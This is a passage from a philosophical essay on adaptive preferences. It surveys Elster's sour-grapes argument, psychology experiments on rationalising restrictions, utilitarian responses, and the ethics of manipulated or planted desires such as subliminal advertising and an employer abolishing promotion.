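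Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested that assumption more directly. In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 people in California a survey containing a forecast that they attributed to a group of experts. The forecast had five versions, with a 51% to 43% victory for Al Gore at one extreme and a victory for George W. Bush by the same margin at the other. Each person then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable it would be for each candidate to win.

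Republicans rated a Bush presidency as less desirable when the forecast gave him a lower chance of winning, and Democrats did the same with Gore. Republicans also rated a Gore presidency as more desirable the more likely it seemed, which Kay and colleagues call a "sweet lemon" reaction. Democrats showed the same trend for Bush, but it was only marginally significant. People who supported neither party showed no trend for either candidate.

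In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that their tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of changing. The change could be an increase or a decrease, and very large or small. Students found a very large decrease less desirable when it was less likely, and minded a very large increase less when it was more likely. Likelihood had no such effect on their ratings of small changes. Kay and colleagues give no standardised effect size, but their statistics imply that the interaction between likelihood and the size of the change accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

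Both experiments suggest that people adjust only when the outcome matters to them, which fits Elster's idea that frustration drives the change. The results fit another of his predictions less well. In 1992 he and the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people savour likely good events and dread likely bad ones. Kay and colleagues took this to mean that a fee increase should have seemed worse to the students as it became more likely.

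Neither experiment made any outcome impossible. A student with a 20% chance of much lower fees can still hope for them. Each participant also saw only one forecast, so the results compare different people rather than the same person's preferences over time.

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent came closer to the fable by making people fail first. Pedersen (2020) summarises their six experiments, which had 1,304 participants, in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*. In five of them, people took a practice trial of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random. The other experiment used feedback on academic performance. As Sjåstad explains in Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, failure might make success look less attractive, as it did to the fox, or more attractive, like greener grass. The results fit the first possibility, as people with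 poor feedback expected less happiness from a future success.

But when participants got a top score on the real test, those who had started badly were about as happy as everyone else. They had been wrong about how success would feel. They were more like La Fontaine's fox, who would enjoy a grape if someone gave him one, than Elster's fox. Kay and colleagues' results can be interpreted the same way. A Republican who finds a Bush presidency less desirable may want the same things from a president as before but expect fewer of them from Bush.

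### When people resist

Restricting something can also make people want it more. Elster called such preferences counteradaptive, and psychologists call the response *reactance*. In an experiment Brehm and colleagues published in 1966, participants found a record more desirable after learning they could not choose it as a gift.

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that people resist a restriction while it is uncertain and accept it once it is certain. They told 76 undergraduates that, according to experts, lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some students also read that a law lowering the limits would definitely take effect, and others that it would take effect if officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those told it was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (a standardised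 coefficient of 0.26), and those told it depended on a vote viewed them less favourably (−0.18, just short of significance). Both effects came from the frequent drivers, for whom the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40.

A second experiment, with 258 people in the United States, concerned a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. One group read about a ban at home and the other about a ban in India. When the ban was certain, the home group said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than the India group did. When officials might still reject the ban, the home group said it mattered more to them than the India group did, even if the chance of rejection was small. The combination of certainty and country accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in their answers, calculated as in the tuition experiment.

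This fits the fable well, since the fox could do nothing about the height of the trellis. It is harder to square with the tuition experiment, where students adjusted their attitudes even though no outcome was certain. Perhaps people resist mainly when someone proposes to take away something they are used to doing, and a change in fees does not feel like that. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that certainty is always enough. They suggest that Americans might not accept a sudden law requiring the state to arrange all marriages, however final it was.

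Outside the laboratory, a change usually becomes certain on a particular date. *Inaugurating Rationalization* describes three field studies in which people rationalised a change more once it had taken effect than while they were waiting for it. One change was a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco. Residents had known the ban was coming, so their attitudes apparently responded to its start as well as to the news of it.

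### Do people notice?

Elster's fox knows he cannot reach the grapes, but he does not notice that his desire has changed, or why. Experimenters have mostly studied whether people remember their choice or attend to a restriction, not whether they notice this kind of change and its cause.

The best-known evidence came from a 2001 study in which Lieberman and colleagues reported that patients with amnesia changed their ratings after a choice much as other people did, although they could hardly remember choosing. This suggested that the change needs no conscious effort to justify the choice. But Izuma and Murayama (2013) warn in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that the study is open to Chen and Risen's objection. A patient who had liked one picture better all along would tend to choose it and then rank it higher the second time, whether or not he remembered the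 choice.

Later work connects the change to episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) was written with Chen and Risen's objection in mind. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) makes the stronger claim that the change depends on such memory. *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* adds that people who misremembered which painting they had first chosen were much more likely to reverse their choice later.

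These results count against an entirely automatic process, but they don't show that people notice their preferences changing. A woman may remember choosing the Monet over the Van Gogh and have no idea that she likes the Van Gogh less than she did yesterday. People also tend to misremember their past attitudes as agreeing with their present ones, which would hide the change from her even if she looked for it.

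Other experiments suggest that the process can happen without much reflection. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments on choice and preference with 189 infants who could not yet talk. An infant who avoids a toy because she didn't choose it earlier is unlikely to be justifying that decision to herself. Adults could still have a more deliberate process in addition to this simple one.

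*Choice-blindness* experiments show that people sometimes know little about their own preferences. A participant looks at two photographs of faces and picks the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give him the other photograph and asks why he chose it. Many don't notice the switch, and they explain a choice they never made. When they later choose again between the same two faces, they tend to favour the one they wrongly believe they picked. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply, because these participants originally chose the other face.

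The participant differs from the fox because he could have had either face and a trick changed his preference. But his case shows that a person can sincerely give reasons for a preference without knowing where it came from. If the nurse who once wanted to be a doctor had never found her diary, we could not have relied on her word that medicine never appealed to her. The experiments would test Colburn's idea of covert influence better if researchers revealed the switch and then asked people to choose again. If a preference then disappeared, it would have depended on the switch staying hidden.

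Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that participants responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. This gives some support to Colburn's view that adaptation works only when people don't notice it, because it suggests that people accept a restriction more readily when they are not thinking about it. However, in the 2012 experiments the whole text was about a coming restriction, and people who believed it was certain still accepted it. They may not have noticed their attitudes shifting, but Laurin and colleagues did not ask them. Kay and colleagues did not ask their participants either. They doubt that the participants were consciously adjusting their ratings, but leave the mechanism open.

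### How far, and for how long?

These experiments do not support Elster's claim that sour grapes overshoots. In the tuition study, students rated a large decrease as less desirable when it was unlikely, but they always rated decreases as more desirable than increases. On average, then, they moved towards indifference without reaching it, and would have met Elster's condition that a strict preference should not reverse. They might have moved further if lower fees had been impossible. The free-choice experiments do not support it either, because a person who chooses one of two prints usually liked it better to begin with, so liking it even more afterwards does not reverse her preference.

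The experiments don't include anyone who set out to change a desire, so they cannot show whether character planners adjust their desires more exactly than people with sour grapes do. The only evidence of overshoot is still Elster's historical examples, and it is hard to know how much the people in them wanted before they gave up.

The evidence on whether the downgrading lasts is mixed. Sjåstad's participants recovered their pleasure in success as soon as they succeeded, so their low opinion of it had not lasted. But *When Flexibility Is Stable* presents evidence that choosing between smells can shape preferences for them over the long term. We can't infer much about a career or a marriage from either result. Someone who gives up an ambition may spend years making new friends and learning other skills, and these could keep her from wanting it again long after the frustration has gone.

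A lottery for places on a popular course would allow a better test. Researchers could ask every applicant, before the draw and again a month later, how much she wanted a place and how the course compared with her second choice. If the losers came to rank the course below a second choice they had once liked less, and the winners did not, losing would have made the losers overshoot. The researchers could then ask the losers to recall their first answers, to find out whether they had noticed the change. A year later, the researchers could offer some of the losers a place.

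## Does a preference count for less because it is adaptive?

Elster objected that utilitarians count satisfied wants without asking how people came to have them. He used the Industrial Revolution in Britain as a test case to show that this leads to wrong conclusions about real people as well as about the fox in the fable.

### Were people better off before industry?

Historians disagree about whether ordinary people in Britain were better off in 1850 than in 1750. They compare wages, death rates, illness and employment. In his essay for Sen and Williams, Elster argues that anyone who cares about welfare must also ask what people wanted at each date. If industry made wants grow faster than the means to satisfy them, people could have had more and been less satisfied.

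Elster describes three states of society. In x, industry has not arrived. In y it has, and people have more than they did. In z, industry has brought even greater benefits or spread them more widely. Elster states his conditions without figures, so the figures below are only an illustration that meets them, and they treat everyone as alike.

| State | Its value to people living in x | Its value to people living in y |
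|---|---|---|
| x, before industry | 10 | 5 |
| y, after industry | 9 | 8 |
| z, more industry | 8 | 12 |

People in x like x best. People in y would not go back to x, but they want z even more, and they are less satisfied than people in x were. Elster imagines them saying, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", while admitting that they would now be miserable without them.

An ordinal utilitarian can use only people's rankings. Since people in x prefer x and people in y prefer y, she cannot choose between x and y. A cardinal utilitarian can compare 10 with 8, so she has to prefer x. Elster thinks a theory of justice should guide our choices in most important situations without strongly violating our moral judgments about particular cases. The ordinal theory gives no guidance here, and he cannot accept the cardinal theory's guidance.

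His reason is that people in y have stopped adapting. In x they wanted only what they had, while in y they want something they cannot yet get. That frustrates them, but Elster thinks it also makes them autonomous. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who wrote that the old rural life was cosy and romantic but "not worthy of human beings". Elster says that Engels may have exaggerated how blissful that life was, but that his judgment was right. We would not want a government to solve social problems with huge doses of tranquillisers, and Elster sees no reason to be happier about people tranquillising themselves by adapting.

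Elster thinks people may be right to accept more frustration than is good for their happiness if they cannot be autonomous without it. He is not relying here on his view that a little frustration is good for people, which a utilitarian could accommodate by planning for the best amount. He accepts that people should not pursue material goods for ever, since the pursuit becomes an addiction at some point, but he denies that they had reached that point in the early stages of industrialisation.

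### Does the argument work?

Elster's premise about value is only that the smallest loss of welfare need not always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy. Someone could accept this and still prefer x, because the premise leaves open how much welfare a given gain in autonomy is worth. In the table, a person who values the end of adaptation at 1 point would choose x, and a person who values it at 3 points would choose y.

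A committed utilitarian will deny that autonomy has value in itself. She can explain our dislike of mass tranquillisers by their effects, since sedated people neglect their children and fail to notice when their rulers rob them. Elster could reply by imagining a drug without these effects. I think many people would still object to it, though perhaps less confidently.

His claim that people in y are more autonomous is harder to defend. His evidence is that their favourite state, z, is out of reach. But they may want z only because their neighbours do, or because shopkeepers have made them want it. Elster himself would not conclude that a want is autonomous just because one bad mechanism did not produce it.

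The example also breaks a rule Elster proposes in the same essay, that a change in what people can get should not reverse their strict preferences. In the table, people prefer x to y before industry and y to x afterwards. The reversal may be harmless if they only learned afterwards what y was like. But if they were happier before they had their new things and would now be miserable without them, they seem to have got used to them. They may have adapted to y while they stopped adapting in another respect, since they want z.

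Elster himself worries about a different reply. Some of the frustration in y may come from false hopes, if people who see a few others rise expect to rise too. Suppose y would be worth 11 without frustration, and frustration lowers its value by 3 points. A utilitarian might refuse to count whatever part of the 3 points comes from irrational beliefs. If that part is more than 2 points, y scores above 10 and she can approve of industry without mentioning autonomy.

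Elster answers that whether we accept utilitarianism should perhaps not depend on facts of this kind, and that even a realistic hope of getting ahead might make people acutely dissatisfied. He admits to "less than perfect confidence" in both answers and leaves the reader to judge them. The first seems weak to me, because utilitarians expect their conclusions to depend on the facts. The second is more plausible, but it needs evidence he does not have.

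A utilitarian could also ask what happens after y. If society moved on to z and people there still valued it at 12, each year in z would make up for one year in y. She could then recommend industry for the sake of later generations. But Elster's conditions do not specify how people would value z once they lived in it, and by then they might want something else they could not have.

### Whose wants should a utilitarian satisfy?

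The cardinal utilitarian who compares 10 with 8 treats satisfaction as a quantity to increase, no matter whose wants produce it. Goodin (1991) rejects this view in *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, arguing that wants have no moral claims apart from the people who have them. He thinks utilitarians should care about how people's lives go and try to make people happy, rather than produce happiness as such. He compares instilling a want in order to satisfy it with giving birth to a person in order to make him happy. Both can increase total satisfaction without satisfying a want that anyone already has.

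Goodin was responding to Barry (1989), whose *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* contains an example from a film comedy. An unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success. The Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star, and someone else takes over his old life, including his house and wife. The songwriter complains that he has not got what he bargained for, and Barry thinks he is right. He wanted his own life to stay the same except that his songs would be hits.

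This suggests a reply to Elster. Sending the people in y back to x and restoring their old tastes would raise their satisfaction from 8 to 10, but it would not give them anything they want. A utilitarian who cares about the wants people actually have can therefore refuse to undo the Industrial Revolution. But she must also leave people in x where they are, because they want to stay. And once the fox has lost interest in grapes, she cannot object to the fence on his behalf. She could say that the fence harmed him when it went up, because he wanted the grapes then, but that objection would not apply to a cub born behind the fence who never hopes for grapes.

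Another view, which Sen and Williams discuss in their introduction to the volume, is that a thing has value only if someone wants it, but its value need not depend on how strongly anyone wants it. They point out the odd consequence that freedom could be very valuable to a prisoner who still wants it slightly, then become worthless when the last of his desire fades. They also consider the deeper objection that a thing can be valuable even if nobody wants it, since people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom.

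The title of Rickard's *Sour grapes, rational desires and objective consequentialism* (1995) names two more ways to revise the theory. If only rational desires counted, a utilitarian could ignore the preference of La Fontaine's fox, who has no evidence that the grapes are unripe, but might still have to count the preference of the clear-sighted fox, who is consistent. If the value of an outcome did not depend on desires, the fence could be bad for both foxes, but someone would have to say what is good for a fox who disagrees.

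Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, starts by assuming that preference utilitarianism is true and shows that it gives little guidance on adaptation. We can satisfy a preference by changing the world or by changing the preference, and the theory does not favour either method. Sometimes changing the preference seems right. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but cannot sing, her parents might do well to interest her in painting. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes her strongly prefer whatever is already the case, even the day of the week on which the last dinosaur died. The theory implies that we should connect everyone to the machine. People may have second-order preferences against such interference, but the machine can change those first.

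Zinke suggests a rule that would keep us out of the machine, under which we satisfy the preferences people have and change only those we cannot satisfy. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify the rule, because its natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, and the theory values only satisfaction. This supports Elster's view that the theory leaves something out. The rule would also have to consider why a preference cannot be satisfied, since a man who fences off a vine should not be able to use the fence to justify removing the fox's appetite for grapes.

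### The mountain guide

Adaptation can look sensible, though Elster's examples make it look like a defeat. Imagine a mountain guide who loses the use of her legs in a fall. For a year she wants little except to climb again. Five years later she runs a small firm that makes maps for walkers, sees far more of her children, and says she would not go back to her old life. She did not plan this change or notice it happening. She has learned a good deal from her new life, but she stopped wanting to climb partly because she no longer could, so her preference is at least partly adaptive.

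A critic might say that an adaptive preference is irrational, that it is not autonomous, or that it is poor evidence of how well the person's life is going. People often make these charges together, but any of them can be true when the others are false. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game. Her preference began in coercion, but it is not irrational, and she would lose something important if anyone stopped her playing. A diner with a nut allergy may rationally and autonomously choose a dish because the menu does not mention nuts, but if the dish contains them, her preference is poor evidence of what is good for her.

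### Is the preference irrational?

Breakey defends people like the guide by returning to the Stoics and Epicureans. Both schools held that happiness is closely related to having satisfied desires, so it is unwise to keep a desire one has almost no chance of satisfying. Breakey lists the harms the guide would suffer if she kept longing to return to the mountains. She would be disappointed each time a treatment failed, and anxious while she waited for the next one. The longing itself would be unpleasant, and it would compete with her other desires, because she could not give her full attention to her maps or her children while planning her return.

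Breakey calls giving up such a desire *Hellenistic adaptation*. He uses "sour grapes" more narrowly than Elster does, for mistakenly inferring "this is not desirable" from "I could not have this". The guide makes no mistake in saying that she no longer wants to climb, but she does if she tells her daughter that climbing is a waste of anyone's life, because she is judging climbing by what her own legs can do.

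One might worry that people who follow this advice will lead smaller lives. Breakey replies that the Stoics, who thought success lay in acting well, did not tell people to give up everything difficult. The guide can make a map with the same patience and care she used to bring to leading a party across a glacier, even if the map sells badly.

This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but Elster can accept it. He agrees that relief from frustration is a benefit, and that his clear-sighted fox is rational on the thin theory. Breakey allows Hellenistic adaptation to be largely unconscious, so the same fox would be an example of it. Elster and Breakey disagree about whether the fox's new preference is autonomous.

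### Is it her own?

Donald Bruckner argues in his 2009 defence of adaptive preferences, which Breakey adopts in part, that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. It then gives her reasons for action, as her other preferences do. The guide's case is simple on this view, because she can say what she likes about her work and her afternoons at home. She also knows both lives, so she isn't endorsing the only one she has ever imagined.

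The test is less convincing for the wife who deliberately resigned herself to her husband's rule. After two years of training herself to be submissive, she would probably endorse her preference for submission. Whether she passes depends partly on how much reflection the test requires. She may endorse the preference out of habit if she only has to think about it briefly, but nobody could pass a test that required knowing what every other life would have been like for them.

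Breakey expects people to endorse accurate and informed adaptation but not misguided adaptation. His example is Epictetus's description of girls who, from the age of fourteen, placed all their hopes in adorning themselves because men valued them only for pleasure. Breakey reads them as adapting to the only route to happiness they could see, unaware of other routes or of how short-lived that happiness would be. If they had known more, they might have rejected the preference. This gives a reason to discount the preference of a wife who has never heard of women living differently, but not that of a wife who knows all about such women and has taught herself not to envy them.

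Breakey also argues that adaptation can give people more control over their lives. Epictetus taught that anyone who can give or refuse us what we want is our master, so we become free by wanting nothing that depends on other people. This is plausible for the guide. If her happiness depended on a surgeon who kept promising a cure, he would have a good deal of power over her. But the wife's husband decides where she goes whether or not she minds. Once she stops wanting to leave the house, he can no longer punish her by locking the door, so she gains control over her peace of mind. She gains little other control, though, and he no longer needs to lock the door to keep her at home.

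The guide can answer this charge better than the wife can, because the guide would endorse her preference knowing what she gave up, and she can still form new ambitions and act on them.

### Is it good evidence of how well she is doing?

Suppose the guide rated her life 8 out of 10 before the accident and rates it 8 now. Her life may be as good as it was, or she may be using the scale differently. For example, she may once have compared each year with her best season in the mountains, and now compare it with her months in hospital.

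We might try to find out by asking whether she would accept a safe and certain cure. If she would accept at once, she still values what she lost, but she may be right that her life is going well, since a person can be happy and still prefer something better. If she would refuse, she may love her present life or be afraid of starting again. Her answer would show how she ranks the two lives, but not how good either one is. We would learn more by asking specific questions, such as whether she looks forward to her work and how often she is in pain.

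We would be wrong to set her opinion aside because it is adaptive. Other people would then have to judge her life for her, and most have never lived with an injury like hers. We have reason to check what she says, since she has adapted, but her experience also makes it more credible. Elster himself gives extra weight to the preferences of people who have tried the alternatives, and the guide has tried both.

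People also sometimes mistake resignation for preference. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought the abuse was painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that Vasanti hated the abuse and believed she had to put up with it, but had not come to prefer it. A researcher who asked only whether she accepted her situation, and not whether she liked it, would get the wrong impression. A utilitarian can count her hatred of the abuse like any other preference, even if Vasanti thinks her own wishes do not matter.

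### Is adaptation the real problem?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. If he is right, philosophers should not revise their theories of morality, welfare or justice merely to deal with adaptation.

The guide's case gives his view some support, because her preference is adaptive and there seems to be little wrong with it. Preferences can also be troubling without being adaptive. A family might teach a woman to put everyone else's wishes before her own, even though she has money, an education and plenty of choices. Her preferences would not have formed in response to a lack of options, but we would worry about them for much the same reasons we worry about the wife's.

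These cases do not settle the question, because adaptation might cause trouble only when combined with something else, such as an unjust restriction or a false belief. In the same way, drink explains many crashes, even though drunk passengers rarely cause them and sober drivers sometimes do.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* is partly an answer to Dorsey. Eftekhari agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic, namely those in which someone mistakenly changes their values when the reasons for them still hold. The guide would make this mistake if she decided that courage had never mattered much just because she could no longer show it on a mountain. But people can make similar mistakes for other reasons. For example, a man might decide that courage does not matter because his new friends are timid. The problem in both cases seems to be changing one's values for a bad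 reason, and Dorsey could accept that without treating adaptation as special.

Dorsey can give a similar answer about injustice. The husband wrongs his wife by forbidding her to work, and he would still wrong her if she had gone on hating it. But her adaptation explains why he can't defend himself by pointing to her contentment. She would have lost less under his rule if she had never wanted to work. Since she gave up that wish because of the rule, the wish is one of the things she lost. Elster's original complaint about the fence was of this kind. Dorsey's argument doesn't refute it, and accepting it doesn't require us to discount her preference for every purpose. If she now prefers quiet evenings to company, her friends have good reason to respect that.

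Breakey draws a similar line in politics. He thinks adaptive preferences give a person good reasons to accept or refuse what happens to her, but do not justify deciding what resources and opportunities other people should have. Suppose the guide's town is considering a climbing course for people who use wheelchairs, and an official asks whether she would like a place. If she says no, he should not press her, but he should not cancel the course because of her answer either. The next person with an injury like hers may want very much to climb again.

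## Where do desires planted by another person fit?

The guide fell by accident, and nobody meant to make her lose interest in climbing. But people often do try to change what others want. A *planted desire* is one that a person deliberately creates in someone else, by any means. A teacher who gets a bored class to love chemistry plants a desire, and so does a cult that trains a recruit to crave its leader's approval. Elster uses *manipulation* more narrowly, only for cases where people shape someone else's wants for their own ends.

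In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Elster compares manipulated wants with adaptive and planned ones. He is replying to Isaiah Berlin's example of a ruler who conditions his subjects to want less. Elster argues that manipulated wants, like wants that adapt without a person's awareness, are not fully autonomous, while wants that a person deliberately shapes can be. Manipulated subjects therefore belong with the fox rather than the Stoic, even if all of them are equally content.

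Later in the essay, Elster writes that we can condemn manipulation "out of hand" on grounds of autonomy, and possibly on grounds of welfare. The "possibly" makes sense because if a ruler has conditioned a man to want only bread, and the man has plenty of it, he has no unsatisfied wants. But Elster does not explain what manipulation does to autonomy, and without that explanation it is hard to say why the cult is worse than the chemistry teacher.

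### Can rulers make their subjects content?

Elster also doubted that manipulation explains much of the contentment among people with few options. This put him at odds with the social theorist Steven Lukes, whose well-known theory of power appeared in a 1974 essay. Lukes (2005) reprinted the essay in *Power* and added a reply to Elster's criticism. When Lukes wrote the essay, Robert Dahl and other American political scientists were measuring power by studying who got their way when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from ever coming up for decision. Lukes went further and argued that the powerful can prevent conflict by stopping others from wanting something in the first place, which he suggested was "the supreme exercise of power".

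Elster found the suggestion ambiguous. It might mean that rulers intentionally give their subjects certain desires, or only that the desires benefit the rulers and that this benefit somehow explains them. He rejected both ideas. He agreed that rulers can inspire useful beliefs and values through their behavior, but only if they are not trying to, because he regarded these attitudes as by-product states. He thought Methodist preaching to workers, for example, succeeded only because the preachers believed it. He also thought the benefit to the rulers explained nothing, since subjects come to want little in order to escape their own frustration.

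In the second edition, Lukes finds this unconvincing. He cannot see why it is impossible to instil beliefs and desires that support obedience, though he agrees that anyone who says it has happened needs evidence. He adds that power can shape people's desires without anybody intending it. He also thinks the benefit to the rulers could help explain the desires after all, if a feedback mechanism connects the two.

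Suppose a mill owner notices that workers from one Methodist chapel are punctual and never strike. He pays for that chapel's new roof, while a more rebellious chapel closes for lack of money. Thirty years later most preachers in the town recommend patience, and all of them are sincere. Elster may be right that a cynical preacher would have failed, but the owner only had to fund sincere ones. If he chose which chapel to support in order to make his workers patient, he planted their patience through those preachers. If he paid for the roof only out of gratitude, nobody planted it, but the workers are still patient partly because their patience benefited him.

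The real cases that Lukes discusses are harder to interpret. One, which he takes from Amartya Sen, is a health survey of widows and widowers in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Women were generally worse off than men in health and nutrition, yet 48.5% of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. The gap suggests that the widows had learned to overlook a lot of hardship. But the survey did not cover what they wanted, and it does not identify anyone who taught them to complain less.

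John Stuart Mill, whom Lukes also quotes, does name the people responsible. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he argued that men wanted women's affection as well as their obedience, and that they used "the whole force of education" to get it by bringing girls up to live for others. But many fathers and teachers probably believed what they taught, as the Methodists did. Mill's explanation is most plausible if some men arranged girls' education for this purpose and many more passed it on in good faith.

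People who seem content may also want more than they show. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed several reasons why subordinates comply, including that they resist in secret, get something in return, or would lose too much by rebelling. None of these requires a change in their desires. Elster is therefore right that we should not infer manipulation merely because people's resignation suits their rulers. But he has not shown that rulers cannot produce resignation on purpose, and sour grapes would give them an easy way to do it.

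### Who intends the change, and does it have to be hidden?

Two questions help sort these cases: who intends the change in a person's wants, and whether the influence would still work if she understood it. The second question comes from Colburn's idea of covert influence, which explains a preference only as long as the influence stays hidden.

| Case | Who intends the change? | Is its working open to the person? | Kind of change |
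|---|---|---|---|
| The fox loses interest in the grapes | Nobody | No | Sour grapes |
| A Stoic trains himself to want only what is up to him | The Stoic | Yes | Character planning |
| A doctor gives a patient good reasons to take up swimming | The doctor | Yes | Persuasion by reasons |
| A cinema flashes hidden advertisements for ice cream | The cinema | No | Manipulation |
| A smoker asks a hypnotist to make her dislike cigarettes | The smoker and the hypnotist | The plan is, though the technique may not be | Character planning with help |
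| An employer abolishes promotion so that staff will come to prefer the jobs they have | The employer | No, although the staff know that promotion has gone | Manipulation by means of sour grapes |

A doctor who persuades a patient to swim for her back plants a desire in her, but there is nothing wrong with that desire. If she learns that he was trying to persuade her, she can go on wanting to swim because swimming is still good for her back.

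However, something other than what the doctor said may have changed the patient's mind. Elster raises this problem in Sen and Williams when he discusses Jürgen Habermas, who thought that citizens should transform one another's preferences through rational public discussion until they agree. Elster replies that people in a minority often conform just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing, even when nobody has forced or manipulated them. If the patient took up swimming only because everyone else in the waiting room nodded, the doctor's reasons had no effect on her, and she is more like the fox.

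The table does not cover every influence. Lukes describes Pierre Bourdieu's theory that people absorb their social position through habits of walking, talking and sitting, and come to see the existing order as natural. Nobody intends this, and people are mostly unaware of it, so both of its answers in the table would match the fox's. But it need not be sour grapes, because a woman who absorbed such habits as a child may never have had an ambition to give up. Lukes wonders whether the idea that bodies store social structure is more than a metaphor.

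### Advertising that works unseen

The cinema example comes from Roger Crisp. In Colburn's retelling, the management inserts single-frame advertisements for ice cream into a film. People who had no wish for ice cream when they sat down want some by the interval, and they assume they want it because it is delicious. The case is imaginary, though Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) reported that messages below the level of perception had increased sales of ice cream and Coke. Heath (2016), in *How Advertisers Seduce Our Subconscious*, notes that the experiment behind this claim was a hoax, but he thinks ordinary advertising does influence people below the level of awareness.

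In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp argues that ordinary advertising overrides people's autonomy because it manipulates them without their knowledge and for no good reason. His example is a cosmetics brand called Pongo Peach. A customer says she buys it to look good, but really she buys it because the advertisements have linked it with her unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp asks whether anyone would buy it if the advertisement told people with a sense of adventure to use this brand. Most people would laugh, so the link seems to work only if the advertisement doesn't state it.

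Crisp was answering Robert Arrington, who had defended advertising in 1982. Arrington held that a desire induced by advertisers can still be a person's own. On his view, a woman wants a face cream autonomously if she is aware that she wants it, really does want it, and does not reject the desire. Lecture notes on Arrington's *Advertising and Behavior Control* contain the obvious objection that desires from subliminal advertisements would then be autonomous too.

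Crisp points out that most of us also have a strong second-order desire that others not manipulate us without our knowledge. The woman in the cinema may be happy to want ice cream and still object to how she came to want it. This is a good reply to Arrington, but it applies only to people who have that second-order desire. A man who did not mind being manipulated would apparently lose no autonomy in the same cinema. Colburn can treat the two alike, because the hidden frames explain both purchases whether or not the buyers would object.

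Crisp also claims that persuasive advertising removes the possibility of decision. That seems too strong, since anyone in the cinema can decide to stay in her seat. The woman who wants ice cream passes Elster's test of freedom to do otherwise, because she knows she is free not to buy it. But that test excludes only wants shaped by necessity, so it doesn't exclude a want that the management planted in her without taking any option away.

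### Asking someone else to do it

The hypnotist's techniques may be as hidden as the cinema's. Zimmerman observes that we usually do not hold a person responsible for acting on preferences that others have induced in her without her consent, for example by conditioning or post-hypnotic suggestion. But the smoker has consented. She wants to stop wanting cigarettes, has failed on her own, and asks for help.

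Colburn has this kind of case in mind when he allows a planner to use covert means. Someone who has failed at open character planning asks an expert in covert preference change to change his preferences. He is still planning his character, because his decision was open. In principle this is no stranger than taking a sleeping pill without knowing its chemistry.

A request covers only what the person asked for, however. Suppose the hypnotist removes the smoker's taste for cigarettes and, in the same session and with the same technique, gives her a fondness for his brother's café. The fondness for the café is manipulation. She will find it difficult to check for this, because she cannot watch the technique and may mistake the new fondness for an ordinary liking. So although her decision was open, she depends on his honesty much more than a Stoic depends on his teacher's.

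### The employer who abolishes promotion

The employer in the table takes something away and relies on his staff to stop wanting it. Suppose many packers in a warehouse hope to become supervisors and resent it when the manager passes them over. He stops promoting packers and hires supervisors from outside. He tells the packers that this will save money, but he really hopes that within a year they will no longer care about promotion. If he knows about the experiments in which people accepted a restriction more readily once it was certain, he will make his decision look final.

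Elster distinguishes sour grapes from manipulation because sour grapes arises within the person, but the packers' case is both. Their own frustration changes their wants, as the fox's did, and the manager has planned on it. He also avoids the difficulty that Elster raised against Lukes. He would probably fail if he ordered the packers to be content or gave speeches about the joys of packing, but he doesn't have to mention contentment.

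Baumann and Cramer's *Power over the Minds of Others* describes the general form of what the manager is doing. A rival can stop someone from bidding at an auction by holding down his arm or threatening him, but he will still want to bid. A more thorough kind of power changes the bidder's preferences, so that he never comes into conflict with the rival. Baumann and Cramer distinguish several ways of doing this. The manager uses what they call ecological power, because he changes the packers' surroundings and their preferences follow. He could also have changed their beliefs, since people adapt to what they think they can get. For example, he might have kept the supervisors' posts and convinced the packers that nobody like them would ever be chosen.

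Suppose the manager of a second warehouse also stops promoting packers, but his only aim is to save money and he gives no thought to what they want. His packers lose interest in promotion too. At the end of the year, the packers in both warehouses have the same wants, formed through the same process. The first manager has behaved worse, but it is hard to see why that should make his packers' wants less autonomous than those of the second group.

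The difference may show up later, for example if packers in the first warehouse start taking evening classes so they can apply for better jobs elsewhere. Their manager then has a reason to change their shifts so that they can't attend, while the second manager does not. A person may grow out of an ordinary adaptive preference when her circumstances improve, but someone who planted a preference in her may try to keep them from improving.

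The case also shows how manipulation can be bad for welfare. If sour grapes only lowers the packers' opinion of the supervisors' jobs, they will complain less but won't like their own work any more than before. A manager who wanted them to be happier could have improved their work.

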